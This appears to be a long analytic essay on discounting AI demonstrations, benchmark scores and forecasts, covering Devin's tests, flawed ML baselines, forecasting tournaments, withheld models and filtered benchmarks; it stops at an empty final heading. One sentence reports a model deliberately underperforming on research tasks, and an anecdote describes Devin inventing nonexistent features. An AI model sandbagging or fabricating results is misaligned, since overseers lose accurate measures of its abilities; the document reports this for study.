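In March 2024, the start-up Cognition introduced Devin as a fully autonomous software engineer. A video showed it completing a paid job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, apparently without human help. Cognition also reported that Devin had resolved 13.86 percent of the issues in SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real problems in open-source software, about three times the previous best. At first, only selected users could try it.

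The software developer Carl Brown reviewed the Upwork video in April. According to TweakTown's *World's 'first AI software engineer' fails 85% of its assigned tasks*, Brown found that Devin had not done the job the client advertised and had fixed only errors in its own code. The client later released a video supporting him.

Devin went on general sale in December 2024. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025), in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*, report that it succeeded at 3 of 20 tasks from their work at the research lab Answer.AI and failed at 14. The other 3 were inconclusive. In one of these, the team had unknowingly asked for something their hosting service did not support, and Devin spent more than a day on it, inventing features that did not exist.

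Devin's first two tasks had gone well. It moved data from one application to another and built a tool for checking claims about the past positions of Jupiter and Saturn. If the team had posted about Devin at that point, they would truthfully have reported a perfect record. Many enthusiastic accounts of new AI tools are probably written at about this stage, before people have run into the failures.

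A developer at Liquid AI got similar results in *Testing Devin* (2024), with one full success and one partial success in ten tasks. Together, the two tests produced 4 full successes in 30 tasks, or 13 percent, almost exactly Cognition's own score on SWE-bench. Such a close match is partly luck, because the tasks were different and there were few of them. But the published score counted the failures, so it needed much less of a discount, and forecasters who relied on it would have had a much better idea of what Devin could do than those who relied on the video.

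By April 2025, the Liquid AI developer was using Devin routinely. *Thoughts on Devin after four months* (2025) compares using Devin to having three to five interns for each engineer, though it still failed when tasks became slightly more complex. Amplifying (2026), which tracks the use of coding agents, counts about 161,000 code changes that Devin has proposed in public projects, and lists long-running software tasks among the work Devin suits best. The count does not measure how many of those changes were good. Coding models in general have improved quickly, however. At the 2025 pace Greenblatt cited, METR's time horizon becomes about six and a half times as long in a year.

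### Weak baselines and missing results in research

Two demonstrations cannot show how common the problem is. Academic research offers better evidence because reviewers can collect and count all the papers on a question. McGreivy and Hakim, whose count of one-sided abstracts appeared earlier, also examined whether the positive results were sound. For *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, they looked for every paper that used machine learning to solve equations related to fluid flow and compared its speed with that of a standard numerical method. Of the 82 papers they found, 76 claimed that machine learning did better, 4 that it did worse, and 2 that the results were similar or mixed.

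Of the 76 papers that claimed a win, 60 (79 percent) had a weak baseline, meaning they underestimated how well the standard method could do. Some compared a fast, rough machine-learning solution with a slow, very accurate standard one. This is unfair because the standard method can also run faster at lower accuracy. Comparing a rough run of the standard method with a very accurate one could also show a large speedup. Others compared machine learning with an inefficient standard method when much faster ones were available.

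McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. The second most cited paper in the review had reported that machine learning was 24 times faster, but it was 10 times slower than the stronger baseline. In the most cited paper, machine learning was still faster, but the speedup shrank from about 1,000 times to 7 times. Seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field, because McGreivy and Hakim mostly chose highly cited papers on fairly simple problems, and their search ended in April 2023.

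They found a clever way to look for missing results too. Physics-informed neural networks, or PINNs, are a popular machine-learning method that researchers generally know to be slower than standard solvers on this kind of problem. If authors reported speed whatever the result, papers on PINNs should mention it about as often as papers that claim a speedup. But 80 percent of the abstracts that claimed a win mentioned speed or computing cost, compared with 8 percent of the abstracts in a random sample of 60 PINN papers. Only 12 percent of the PINN papers mentioned it anywhere. On these figures, an abstract is 4.6 times as likely to leave out speed if its authors think their method is slow, so readers can learn something from the omission. (Some PINN researchers may have had goals other than speed, which would explain part of the difference.)

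Other errors make the AI itself look better than it is. Data leakage happens when a model has access, during training or testing, to information it would not have in real use. For example, one study predicted whether patients had high blood pressure from data that included whether they took drugs for it. Leakage is usually an honest mistake, but it tends to raise a model's score, and researchers are more likely to publish high scores than low ones.

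Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together had found errors in 294 papers. Every review reported leakage. They also examined research on predicting civil wars, where several papers had claimed that complex machine-learning models were far better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. All of those claims failed when Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage.

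By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. Neither total shows how common leakage is. Kapoor and Narayanan were looking for reviews that had found errors, so their own evidence is selected, and they describe the first total as a lower bound. Among reviews that report how many papers they examined, the share affected ranges from 18 of 122 in one review of neuroimaging to 156 of 171 in a review of legal research. According to the Princeton page, an error of this kind does not prove a claim false. It may only mean that the evidence is too weak or that the claim holds more narrowly than stated.

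Corrections seldom reach the people who read the original claim. Thomas (2025), in *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored*, describes a paper in *Nature Communications* that used a language model to predict what 450 unknown enzymes do. That paper had 22,000 views and was in the top 5 percent of research for online attention, but finding errors in such results is painstaking and gets little reward. The problem extends beyond AI. *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* cites a finding that after a paper fails to replicate, only 3 percent of the articles that cite it also cite the failed replication.

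### A test that found no selective reporting

One recent test appears to point the other way. Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026), in *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, collected 2,507 comparisons between methods from 268 scientific papers, including 1,122 in which AI replaced an older method. To check for selective reporting of computing costs, they tested whether papers gave a numerical cost more often when AI performed better. They found no link (p = 0.81, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about four times in five).

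This test covers very little. Researchers who wanted to hide an embarrassing cost would omit it however well the AI performed, and the test did not examine whether figures were missing more often when AI was expensive. The published data suggest that they were. AI cost more than the older method in 55 percent of the comparisons with a numerical cost and in 71 percent of those without one. Part of this gap arises because papers more often gave figures when AI replaced scientific simulations, which usually cost more to run than AI does. Manso and colleagues also suggest that studies with numerical costs may be more detailed. But selective reporting would produce a gap in the same direction. The sample also excludes papers with no cost information, and an analysis of published comparisons cannot account for unpublished ones.

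The data from Manso and colleagues are more of a problem for the sceptics in another respect, because AI performed worse than the older method in just under a third of the 1,122 comparisons. Researchers therefore do publish many results in which AI does worse. McGreivy and Hakim, however, found such a result in only 4 of 82 papers. The difference may be partly because many of the papers in the larger collection compared several methods and were by researchers with no particular stake in AI. If so, the size of the discount should depend on who wrote each paper and what they wanted to show.

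### What the sceptics conclude about the future

McGreivy goes further than Tao by drawing a conclusion about where AI is heading. As a doctoral student, he tried PINNs on a very simple equation from plasma physics, and they did badly. He presented the failure only as a poster at an obscure conference, and four years passed before anyone published a paper on how PINNs fail. In *I got fooled by AI-for-science hype*, he advises people to treat impressive results from AI in science with "instinctive skepticism", as they would a surprising result about nutrition. Barring major breakthroughs, he expects AI to be a normal tool that brings incremental and uneven progress, and he doubts that it will fully automate science any time soon, if ever.

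Sceptics who make this kind of forecast argue that announcements have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because there would be plenty of them whether or not AI was about to transform science. This is a good argument against updating, but it does not show that AGI is far off. Someone who disregards all the announcements is left with their prior, which may favour an early or a late date. Sceptics need a separate reason to expect a late date, such as the slow spread of earlier technologies.

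It is also uncertain how much the research on fluid equations applies to the models that AGI forecasters follow. McGreivy notes that he is writing about special-purpose models, which scientists train for one kind of problem, not about the use of large language models. *The new AI for science is different* argues more generally that sceptics are mistaken to judge systems based on language models by experience with narrower methods. This objection is right about capability, since a neural network that solves one equation badly is no evidence about a model that writes software. It is weaker as a point about how results are reported. McGreivy thinks the basic problem is that the people who evaluate AI models also benefit from the results, which is at least as true of a company announcing its own model.

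After a month with Devin, Husain and colleagues found that social media excitement and company valuations had little to do with how useful a tool was, and that the best signal came from detailed accounts by people who had used one to ship a product. Their own write-up is a good example of what they recommend, because it lists every task they tried.

### Whether the discount is only a delay

Someone who expects AGI soon can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the early demonstrations were mostly premature, not wrong. Gemini can now take in live video and speech, and developers give Devin real work. In January 2026, Tao put AI's success rate on open Erdős problems at a percentage point or two, and wrote that these successes were not yet a sign that the typical open problem was within reach. Models that were public by late May did well on a different set of problems. Tao reports in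 his August essay that the organisers of First Proof, an independent test, gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never been posted online. At least one system produced an acceptable solution to seven of them. The two results are not directly comparable, but anyone who took Tao's caution about January's tools as a forecast for the months ahead would probably have been surprised. On this view, forecasters should believe a flattering demonstration but expect the real ability to arrive some months later.

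If demonstrations always come about a year before working products, a forecaster who treats them as working products will date each ability a year too early but, as with a constant exaggeration in staff surveys, will still be right about how fast AI is improving. A one-year error is small for someone who expects AGI in the 2050s, but it may matter a great deal for shorter forecasts. Kokotajlo's August median for the Automated Coder, for example, was only 15 months away.

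The Gemini case supports the reply. Parts of what the video appeared to show were already possible with a rival's model, so for those parts the video exaggerated Google's position more than what AI could do. Forecasters mostly care about the best AI from any company, so the right delay for them was close to zero. The evidence on Devin is weaker, because neither group of testers published a second count on the same tasks, and nobody can tell from Devin's growing use when, or whether, it became the engineer Cognition had advertised.

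However, these examples are also selected, because people remember the demonstrations whose claims came true and forget many of the others. A fair test would list the prominent demonstrations from a given year and check how many of their claims came true and how long each took. PINNs would count as a failure on such a list. Six years after McGreivy first tried them, the paper that introduced them had 14,000 citations, and researchers widely accepted that PINNs could not generally compete with standard methods at solving equations of this kind. A forecaster who had expected the original claims to come true a year or two late would still have been wrong.

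Later success also does not prove that the demonstration was good evidence when it appeared. Gemini improved because Google kept developing it, and the edited video gave viewers little basis for predicting how quickly it would improve. Forecasters who ignore a demonstration can still update when outsiders test the system, so the harm from a large discount depends on how long they wait for those tests. For the parts of the Gemini video that the developer rebuilt with GPT-4 Vision, the wait was less than a week. For Devin, it was about nine months, until the product went on general sale.

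## The view that the discount should be small

Most predictions of AI progress have turned out too low, whereas they should have turned out too high if flattering announcements had misled forecasters. People who favour a small discount conclude that forecasters were already too cautious about the published evidence, and that discounting it further would have made their predictions worse.

The pattern goes back at least to 2022, when 169 experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) entered a forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Four were about AI, three on benchmark scores and one on whether AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. On average, superforecasters had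 given the actual outcomes of these four questions a probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. For the gold medal, which AI achieved in July 2025, superforecasters had given 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent.

The same forecasters were too optimistic about green technology. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. So they did not underestimate every new technology, and if hype had swayed their AI forecasts, they might have overestimated AI progress too.

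### The AI Digest survey

A survey of forecasts for 2025 is a harder test, because most of the people who answered it already expected AI to advance very quickly and so were among the people most likely to believe the companies' publicity. AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people through X and its own newsletter. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, half of them expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

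Respondents predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. They also predicted the combined annualized revenue (a recent period's sales projected over a full year) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised some of the starting figures.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
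| RE-Bench: open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: real software problems | 55%, then 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very difficult mathematics | 2%, then 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

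The median forecast was almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high only on SWE-bench Verified. (The OSWorld comparison is loose, because a July 2025 update changed most of the benchmark's tasks.) The median forecast was furthest off on revenue. Some respondents also gave a range they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer. These ranges contained the answer 87 percent of the time for SWE-bench Verified but only 58 percent of the time for revenue.

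Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey's $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the right starting point. The outdated figure therefore accounts for about 40 percent of the error. The rest came from revenue growing about 4.8-fold in a year, which most respondents did not expect.

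Respondents overestimated how much the public would worry about technology. Their median forecast was that 2 percent of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6 percent did.

### Todd's scoring of 18 months of forecasts

Todd covers a wider range of forecasts: those by superforecasters, AI experts, the public and company leaders, those in the scenario *AI 2027*, and Todd's own. Todd mostly compares published numerical forecasts with the latest figures, question by question. Many of the forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month.

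Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and experts underestimated it too, though by less. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of its members, predicted a FrontierMath score of 32 percent by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. The best score reached 94 percent in September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, Todd forecast 23 percent for the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast in every group, but AI had already scored 53 percent by the end of 2025.

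The largest errors concerned mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem comparable to a Millennium Prize problem. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and it has since proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. Todd had given a 7 percent chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because answering difficult questions with known answers seemed a long way from having new ideas. Sceptics recommend this kind of caution about benchmark scores, but here it was far too strong.

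Company leaders were the main group to overestimate AI progress, and by Todd's estimate they did so only slightly. Advances they expected within six months took six to 18 months. They had seen their companies' failures and successes, yet they forecast faster progress than people who had seen mostly successes. This suggests that the hidden failures were not bad enough to make an informed person pessimistic. The evidence is weak, though, because company leaders benefit from bold predictions whatever they have seen.

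Newer results from the panel follow the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panellists' forecasts, made between 20 April and 11 May, of how long METR's time horizon would be by the end of 2026 at a success rate of 80 percent rather than the usual 50. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This is better evidence than a developer's benchmark score because METR is independent.

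### OpenAI's restated revenue

Revenue is the part of Todd's comparison that depends least on test scores. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it reached $100 billion by July. But two weeks before Todd's article appeared, *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's figure at $50 billion, not the $70 billion that news outlets had widely reported in September.

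The higher figure was an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting. If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's AI through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales.

The restatement makes superforecasters' error smaller but probably does not remove it. Todd puts Anthropic's annualized revenue in September at about $65 billion. Adding $50 billion for OpenAI gives $115 billion, well above the forecast with three months to go. That total mixes two accounting methods. Using Anthropic's method for both companies would give $135 billion. Using OpenAI's method for both would give about $96 billion, only slightly above the forecast, if Anthropic's figure shrank in the same proportion as OpenAI's did. Anthropic may depend more heavily on cloud partners than OpenAI does, in which case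 its figure would shrink more and the total could fall to the forecast or below it.

The 2025 result is better supported. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) puts OpenAI's annualized revenue alone at about $20 billion, more than the median respondent to the AI Digest survey had expected from three companies combined.

### Forecasters who expected too much

Some well-informed people did predict faster progress than occurred. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded *AI 2027*, which they had helped to write, they found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 percent of the pace in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 percent. The scenario predicted a top score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. They had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025,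 an error about the present of the kind that evidence overstating AI capability would cause.

Staff of the AI Futures Project made similar mistakes in the AI Digest survey. The project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* names three staff members who each did worst, relative to other respondents, on a benchmark where they had overestimated progress. They still finished 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, so their optimism did little harm to their overall results.

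How accurate forecasters appear also depends on which predictions someone chooses to score. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public predictions about AI, and by September it had marked only one of five settled predictions as correct. The failures included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions are often extreme, so a list of them will contain many that expected too much progress.

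Todd's examples, by contrast, come mostly from benchmarks and mathematics, where AI has advanced very quickly. Forecasters have been less accurate about AI's effects on society. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for 2026. The scenario correctly described chatbots developing into agents, but it predicted a much larger surge in AI propaganda than occurred.

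The many forecasts that proved too low are also not independent pieces of evidence. AI progress sped up after 2024, and Todd recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Forecasters who guessed that it wouldn't last got many questions wrong for the same reason.

### What a published score can confirm

Most benchmark forecasts resolve on published scores, which are subject to the same selection effects as the evidence behind the forecasts. Suppose an AI's real level is 30 percent and developers' choices about testing and reporting add 10 points. A forecaster who predicts a published score of 40 percent will be exactly right, but no one could detect the extra 10 points from that result. If those choices add 15 points a year later and the forecaster allows for only 10, the next forecast will be too low. Forecasts that are too low can therefore be a sign of growing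 selection.

The Cybench question was partly about what companies would publish. Many respondents expected developers to hold back high scores on this cybersecurity benchmark because such scores could bring more scrutiny. The median forecast was 20 points too low, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to this expectation and to respondents not extrapolating the existing trend.

FrontierMath is a better test because Epoch's own evaluations resolved the question, but a starting score that was too high could still offset an underestimate of the rise. The starting figure of about 25 percent was OpenAI's own result for o3, while that model's highest score in Epoch's tests was about 18.7 percent. By Epoch's measure, the best score then rose 22 points, to 40.7 percent at the end of the year. Someone who started from 25 percent and predicted 40 was almost exactly right, despite expecting a rise of only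 15 points. Someone who correctly expected a 22-point rise would have predicted 47 percent and looked too optimistic.

The same question gives a rough estimate of the right discount, because some people answered before OpenAI announced o3 and others afterwards. The median answer was about 30 percent below the final score before the announcement and about 10 percent above it afterwards. The median therefore moved by about 40 when it should have moved by about 30, so the right update was about three quarters of the actual one. People who answered without knowing about o3 were much further off than those who took an inflated score roughly at face value. This supports a small but nonzero discount, though it is only one question and the two groups were different people, so the fraction could be quite different elsewhere.

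Revenue is a partly separate check on capability. A company can publish the best of ten scores, but customers who keep paying usually know whether the product works for them. However, customers read the announcements too, and some of their spending may be on trials they later abandon. Revenue can also rise faster than capability when more people buy the same product. Companies have some choice in how they present it, as OpenAI did when it gave investors the figures behind the $70 billion.

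### Slow updating

Forecasters may have made two mistakes that offset each other. Suppose the published evidence exaggerates progress by half, and forecasters move only half as far as the evidence would justify if taken at face value. They will expect 75 percent of the progress that occurs, so their forecasts will be too low even though the evidence was inflated. They should then discount the evidence but respond more strongly to what remains. Someone who looked only at their record would conclude that they should not discount the evidence.

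Forecasters seem to update slowly. Superforecasters' predictions were too low in 2022, and the panel's were still too low in 2026, after several years of surprises in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists twice, about nine months apart, to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Experts raised their average rating by 0.20 and superforecasters by 0.39. These changes are modest, but faster progress in one year need not greatly change what someone expects by 2040.

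Todd attributes the errors to two mistakes that have little to do with trust. Many of the early forecasts fell halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer one. Todd had also not realized that, on the usual curve of benchmark progress, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20 percent. A forecaster could make both mistakes with perfectly representative evidence. In the 2022 tournament, which also covered subjects other than AI, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

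Accuracy in short-run forecasts is also a poor guide to whose AGI date to believe. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to outdo human workers at everything by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as those who expected this later. Epoch AI points out that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards AGI can expect rapid gains on them and still expect AGI to take decades. The panel's median expert, for example, expects AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives this century, under a definition that requires AI to outperform strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work.

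### Questions that would separate the explanations

Forecasters could learn more from three questions about the same kind of task: what an outsider's test of today's best model would show now, what score developers will report in a year, and what the outsider's test, with newly written tasks, will show in a year. The table gives the errors to expect under three explanations of why forecasts have been too low.

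| Explanation | Outsider's score today | Developers' score in a year | Outsider's score in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evidence is sound, and forecasters expect too little progress | About right | Too low | Too low by the same amount |
| The evidence exaggerates by a fixed amount, which forecasters overlook, and they expect too little progress | Too high | Too low | Less far below, or too high |
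| The exaggeration is growing, and forecasters allow only for its present size | About right | Too low | About right |

All three explanations predict that forecasts of developers' scores will be too low, so we can't use the existing record on such scores to tell them apart. The outsider would have to promise in advance to publish the results, or forecasters would again be guessing what someone will choose to report. Revenue questions should specify an accounting method for the same reason.

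An experiment could measure the discount. Researchers would show an announcement to a randomly chosen half of a group of forecasters, ask everyone to predict an outside evaluator's next result, and later compare both halves' predictions with that result. If seeing the announcement moved predictions in the right direction but too far, the excess would show how much forecasters should have discounted it. Forecasts made before and after the o3 announcement came close to such an experiment by accident, but nobody had randomly assigned the forecasters to answer before or after it.

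## The view that public evidence understates what AI can do

Public evidence can understate AI capability because developers withhold some of their strongest models and most dangerous findings, and tests often miss some of what a model can do. A forecaster who corrects only for selection that makes AI look better than it is could therefore predict too late a date for AGI.

### Withheld models and findings

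More than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to the news site Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). They described unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, and said many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some people at both companies want to keep future frontier models for internal use, in which case outsiders might never test the best systems.

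Some developers withhold weak results to look good, and others withhold strong ones because they fear misuse, so what a forecaster can learn from silence depends on the developer's motive. Suppose a strong system would find a serious flaw in widely used software 80 percent of the time, and a weak system 10 percent of the time. A forecaster starts with a 20 percent probability that a developer's system is strong, then hears of no flaw. If the forecaster assumes the developer would have announced one, the estimate should fall to about 5 percent. If the developer keeps all such findings secret, silence is equally likely from either system, and the estimate should stay at 20 percent. Secrecy therefore removes a reason to lower the estimate, but raising it would require some sign of what the developer is hiding.

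Cryptography provides one example. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that the company's researchers found with a Claude model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and the other improved on known attacks against a cut-down version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This time the companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

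Outsiders cannot check the December findings, but they can see how the companies are responding. Both had planned to take several years to move their own systems to newer cryptography, but are now doing it by mid-2027. The move is expensive, so it is better evidence than a hint would be. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that the unreleased models found something important, but cannot tell how often they succeed at such work or how quickly they are improving. The missing dates matter most for judging the rate of improvement.

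### The lag before outsiders can test

Outsiders usually can't test a model until its developer has tested and released it, and they then need time to run their own tests and publish the results. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI said Astra would soon be broadly available, but that only trusted testers would initially get its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). Anyone else who initially tested Astra's cybersecurity capabilities would have underestimated them.

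Other models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic's staff used heavily for coding and other work but that the company had no plans to release. Anthropic reported a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks, though a smaller one than between Opus 4.6 and its Mythos model earlier in the year. It also warned that its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability, so even Anthropic could not say precisely how much stronger Model 2 was.

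The effect of a lag depends on how fast AI is improving. At the 2025 pace, with METR's time horizon doubling every 135 days, a model three months ahead of the public ones could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long, and a model six months ahead could handle tasks about 2.5 times as long. These are large differences in capability, but they make the date AGI first exists only three or six months earlier.

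Nobody outside the companies knows how long the lag is. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, examines a METR chart of Anthropic's public and internal models. Two internal models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates. On a trend of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress, which is hard to reconcile with "far more powerful". The people who spoke to Axios may have had newer models in mind.

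Some forecasts need no correction for the lag because they already use evidence from inside the companies. The AI Futures Project draws on surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose answers reflect the models they were using at the time, including any unreleased ones. The correction applies to inputs that outsiders measured on public models.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means the prompts, tools, computing budget and tuning that testers use to draw out a model's best performance. If a model fails a task, testers know only that it failed under those conditions. A low score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, unless leaked answers or lucky guesses have inflated it.

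The computing budget can greatly affect results even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested models on elementary tasks such as counting objects in a picture. A model passed a task only if it answered all four versions correctly on each of four tries, so one error in sixteen answers meant failure. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 35 percent of the tasks at low reasoning effort, where it did little intermediate work before answering, and 68 percent at its highest setting. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 8 percent with no intermediate reasoning and 45 percent at high effort.

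However, no standard correction exists. Extra effort made no measurable difference to another model, Gemini 4 Neon. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it added 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but only 3 on visual ones. A budget can also be spent on more attempts, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds.

Tests that limit models' tools and attempts may hide an acceleration in AI progress. Epoch AI found that progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models on other measures, but not on an index built from WeirdML V2, a coding test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests, as one possible explanation, that developers had not focused their recent training on such conditions.

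Results also depend on the prompt. The typed hints used to make Google's Gemini video misled viewers about how the model performed without help, but a tester who wanted to know the most it could do might deliberately use similar hints.

A test's answer format can hide progress. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) give an example in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, from a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories. When OpenAI asked its models to pick one correct answer from a list, o1 and its successor o3 both scored 59 percent. When the test's creators used a harder format that required every correct answer, o1 scored 35 percent and o3 scored 44. Scores on the easier format may have been near their ceiling. Reed and colleagues also compared reports on chemical and biological tests from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. None gave full details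 of elicitation, so readers could not judge how much better the models might have done.

Models can also underperform without any obvious sign. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models did this on some research tasks.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Some benchmarks understate what AI can do by design. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 very difficult academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts. Before submitting a question, each expert had to try it on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for human review. At launch, GPT-4o scored 2.7 percent and o1 scored 8 percent, while o3-mini scored 13.4 percent on the questions without images.

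Phan and colleagues acknowledge that these scores were low partly by design. They attribute the correct answers to noise, because a model can fail a question once and get it right the next time. As an extreme example, suppose a model answers each of 1,000 candidate questions correctly half the time, and a question enters the benchmark only if the model fails it on a single try. About 500 questions will get in, all of which the model has just failed. If the same model is tested on them again, it will score about 50 percent, an apparent gain of 50 points even though the model has not changed.

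Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Running the old model again removes the false gain, but the benchmark still exaggerates later progress because it leaves out the questions the old model always got right. The next example has a more realistic mixture of questions. The new model always solves the questions the old one solved half the time, and it solves half of those the old one never solved.

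| How often the old model is right | Questions submitted | Questions kept | Old model correct on a rerun | New model correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 400 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 200 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Never | 400 | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 50 (10%) | 300 (60%) |

On all 1,000 questions, the old model would score 50 percent and the new one 80 percent, a gain of 30 points. On the benchmark, the gain is 50 points. The filter makes the old model look much weaker than it was and progress look faster. Correcting for it raises the estimate of what AI could do when the benchmark appeared, but lowers the estimate of how quickly AI has improved since. A forecaster who made only the first correction would expect AGI too soon.

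The same filter lets in faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question goes through. Suppose 19 percent of all submitted questions pass the filter, and 3 percent of all submitted questions have a wrong official answer and pass. Faulty questions would then be about 16 percent of those sent to human reviewers. The reviewers should catch some of them, but *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from the finished exam had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible, so a perfect model would lose marks on all 16.

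*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) found incorrect solutions, ambiguous questions or grading mistakes in all six physics benchmarks its experts audited, and concluded that these flaws made the benchmarks substantially understate what leading models could do. On the corrected sets, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90 percent of the problems at least once in four tries. Such errors barely lower the score of a model that solves 10 percent of problems, but they can make a model that solves nearly all of them appear to have stopped improving.

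### Failures chosen for attention

Critics of AI select evidence as well. A screenshot of a leading model miscounting the letters in a word is more likely to spread than one of a correct answer. If a million people each ask a question that a model gets wrong once in 10,000 attempts, about 100 will see it fail, and any of them can post the result. This is the reverse of best-of-n reporting, since the worst of many attempts is taken to represent them all.

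Kelly and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, based their test on the kinds of AI mistake people share on social media. They wrote new, simple, familiar questions that it would be surprising to see a leading model get wrong. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Yet the five best models they later tested answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try.

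Newer models explain part of this, but a question could also pass the filter easily. Even if each of the five models answered a question correctly 95 percent of the time, the chance of at least one mistake in the 20 tries would be 64 percent. So a forecaster who sees a viral failure should ask how many people tried the question and whether the latest models still get it wrong.

These failures do matter for reliability, which AI needs for work that nobody checks. The same five models got all 16 answers right on only 80 to 92 percent of the tasks. A viral failure can disprove a claim that a model never makes a certain mistake. But neither a viral failure nor a single announced success shows how often the result occurs.

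### How much stronger the hidden models are

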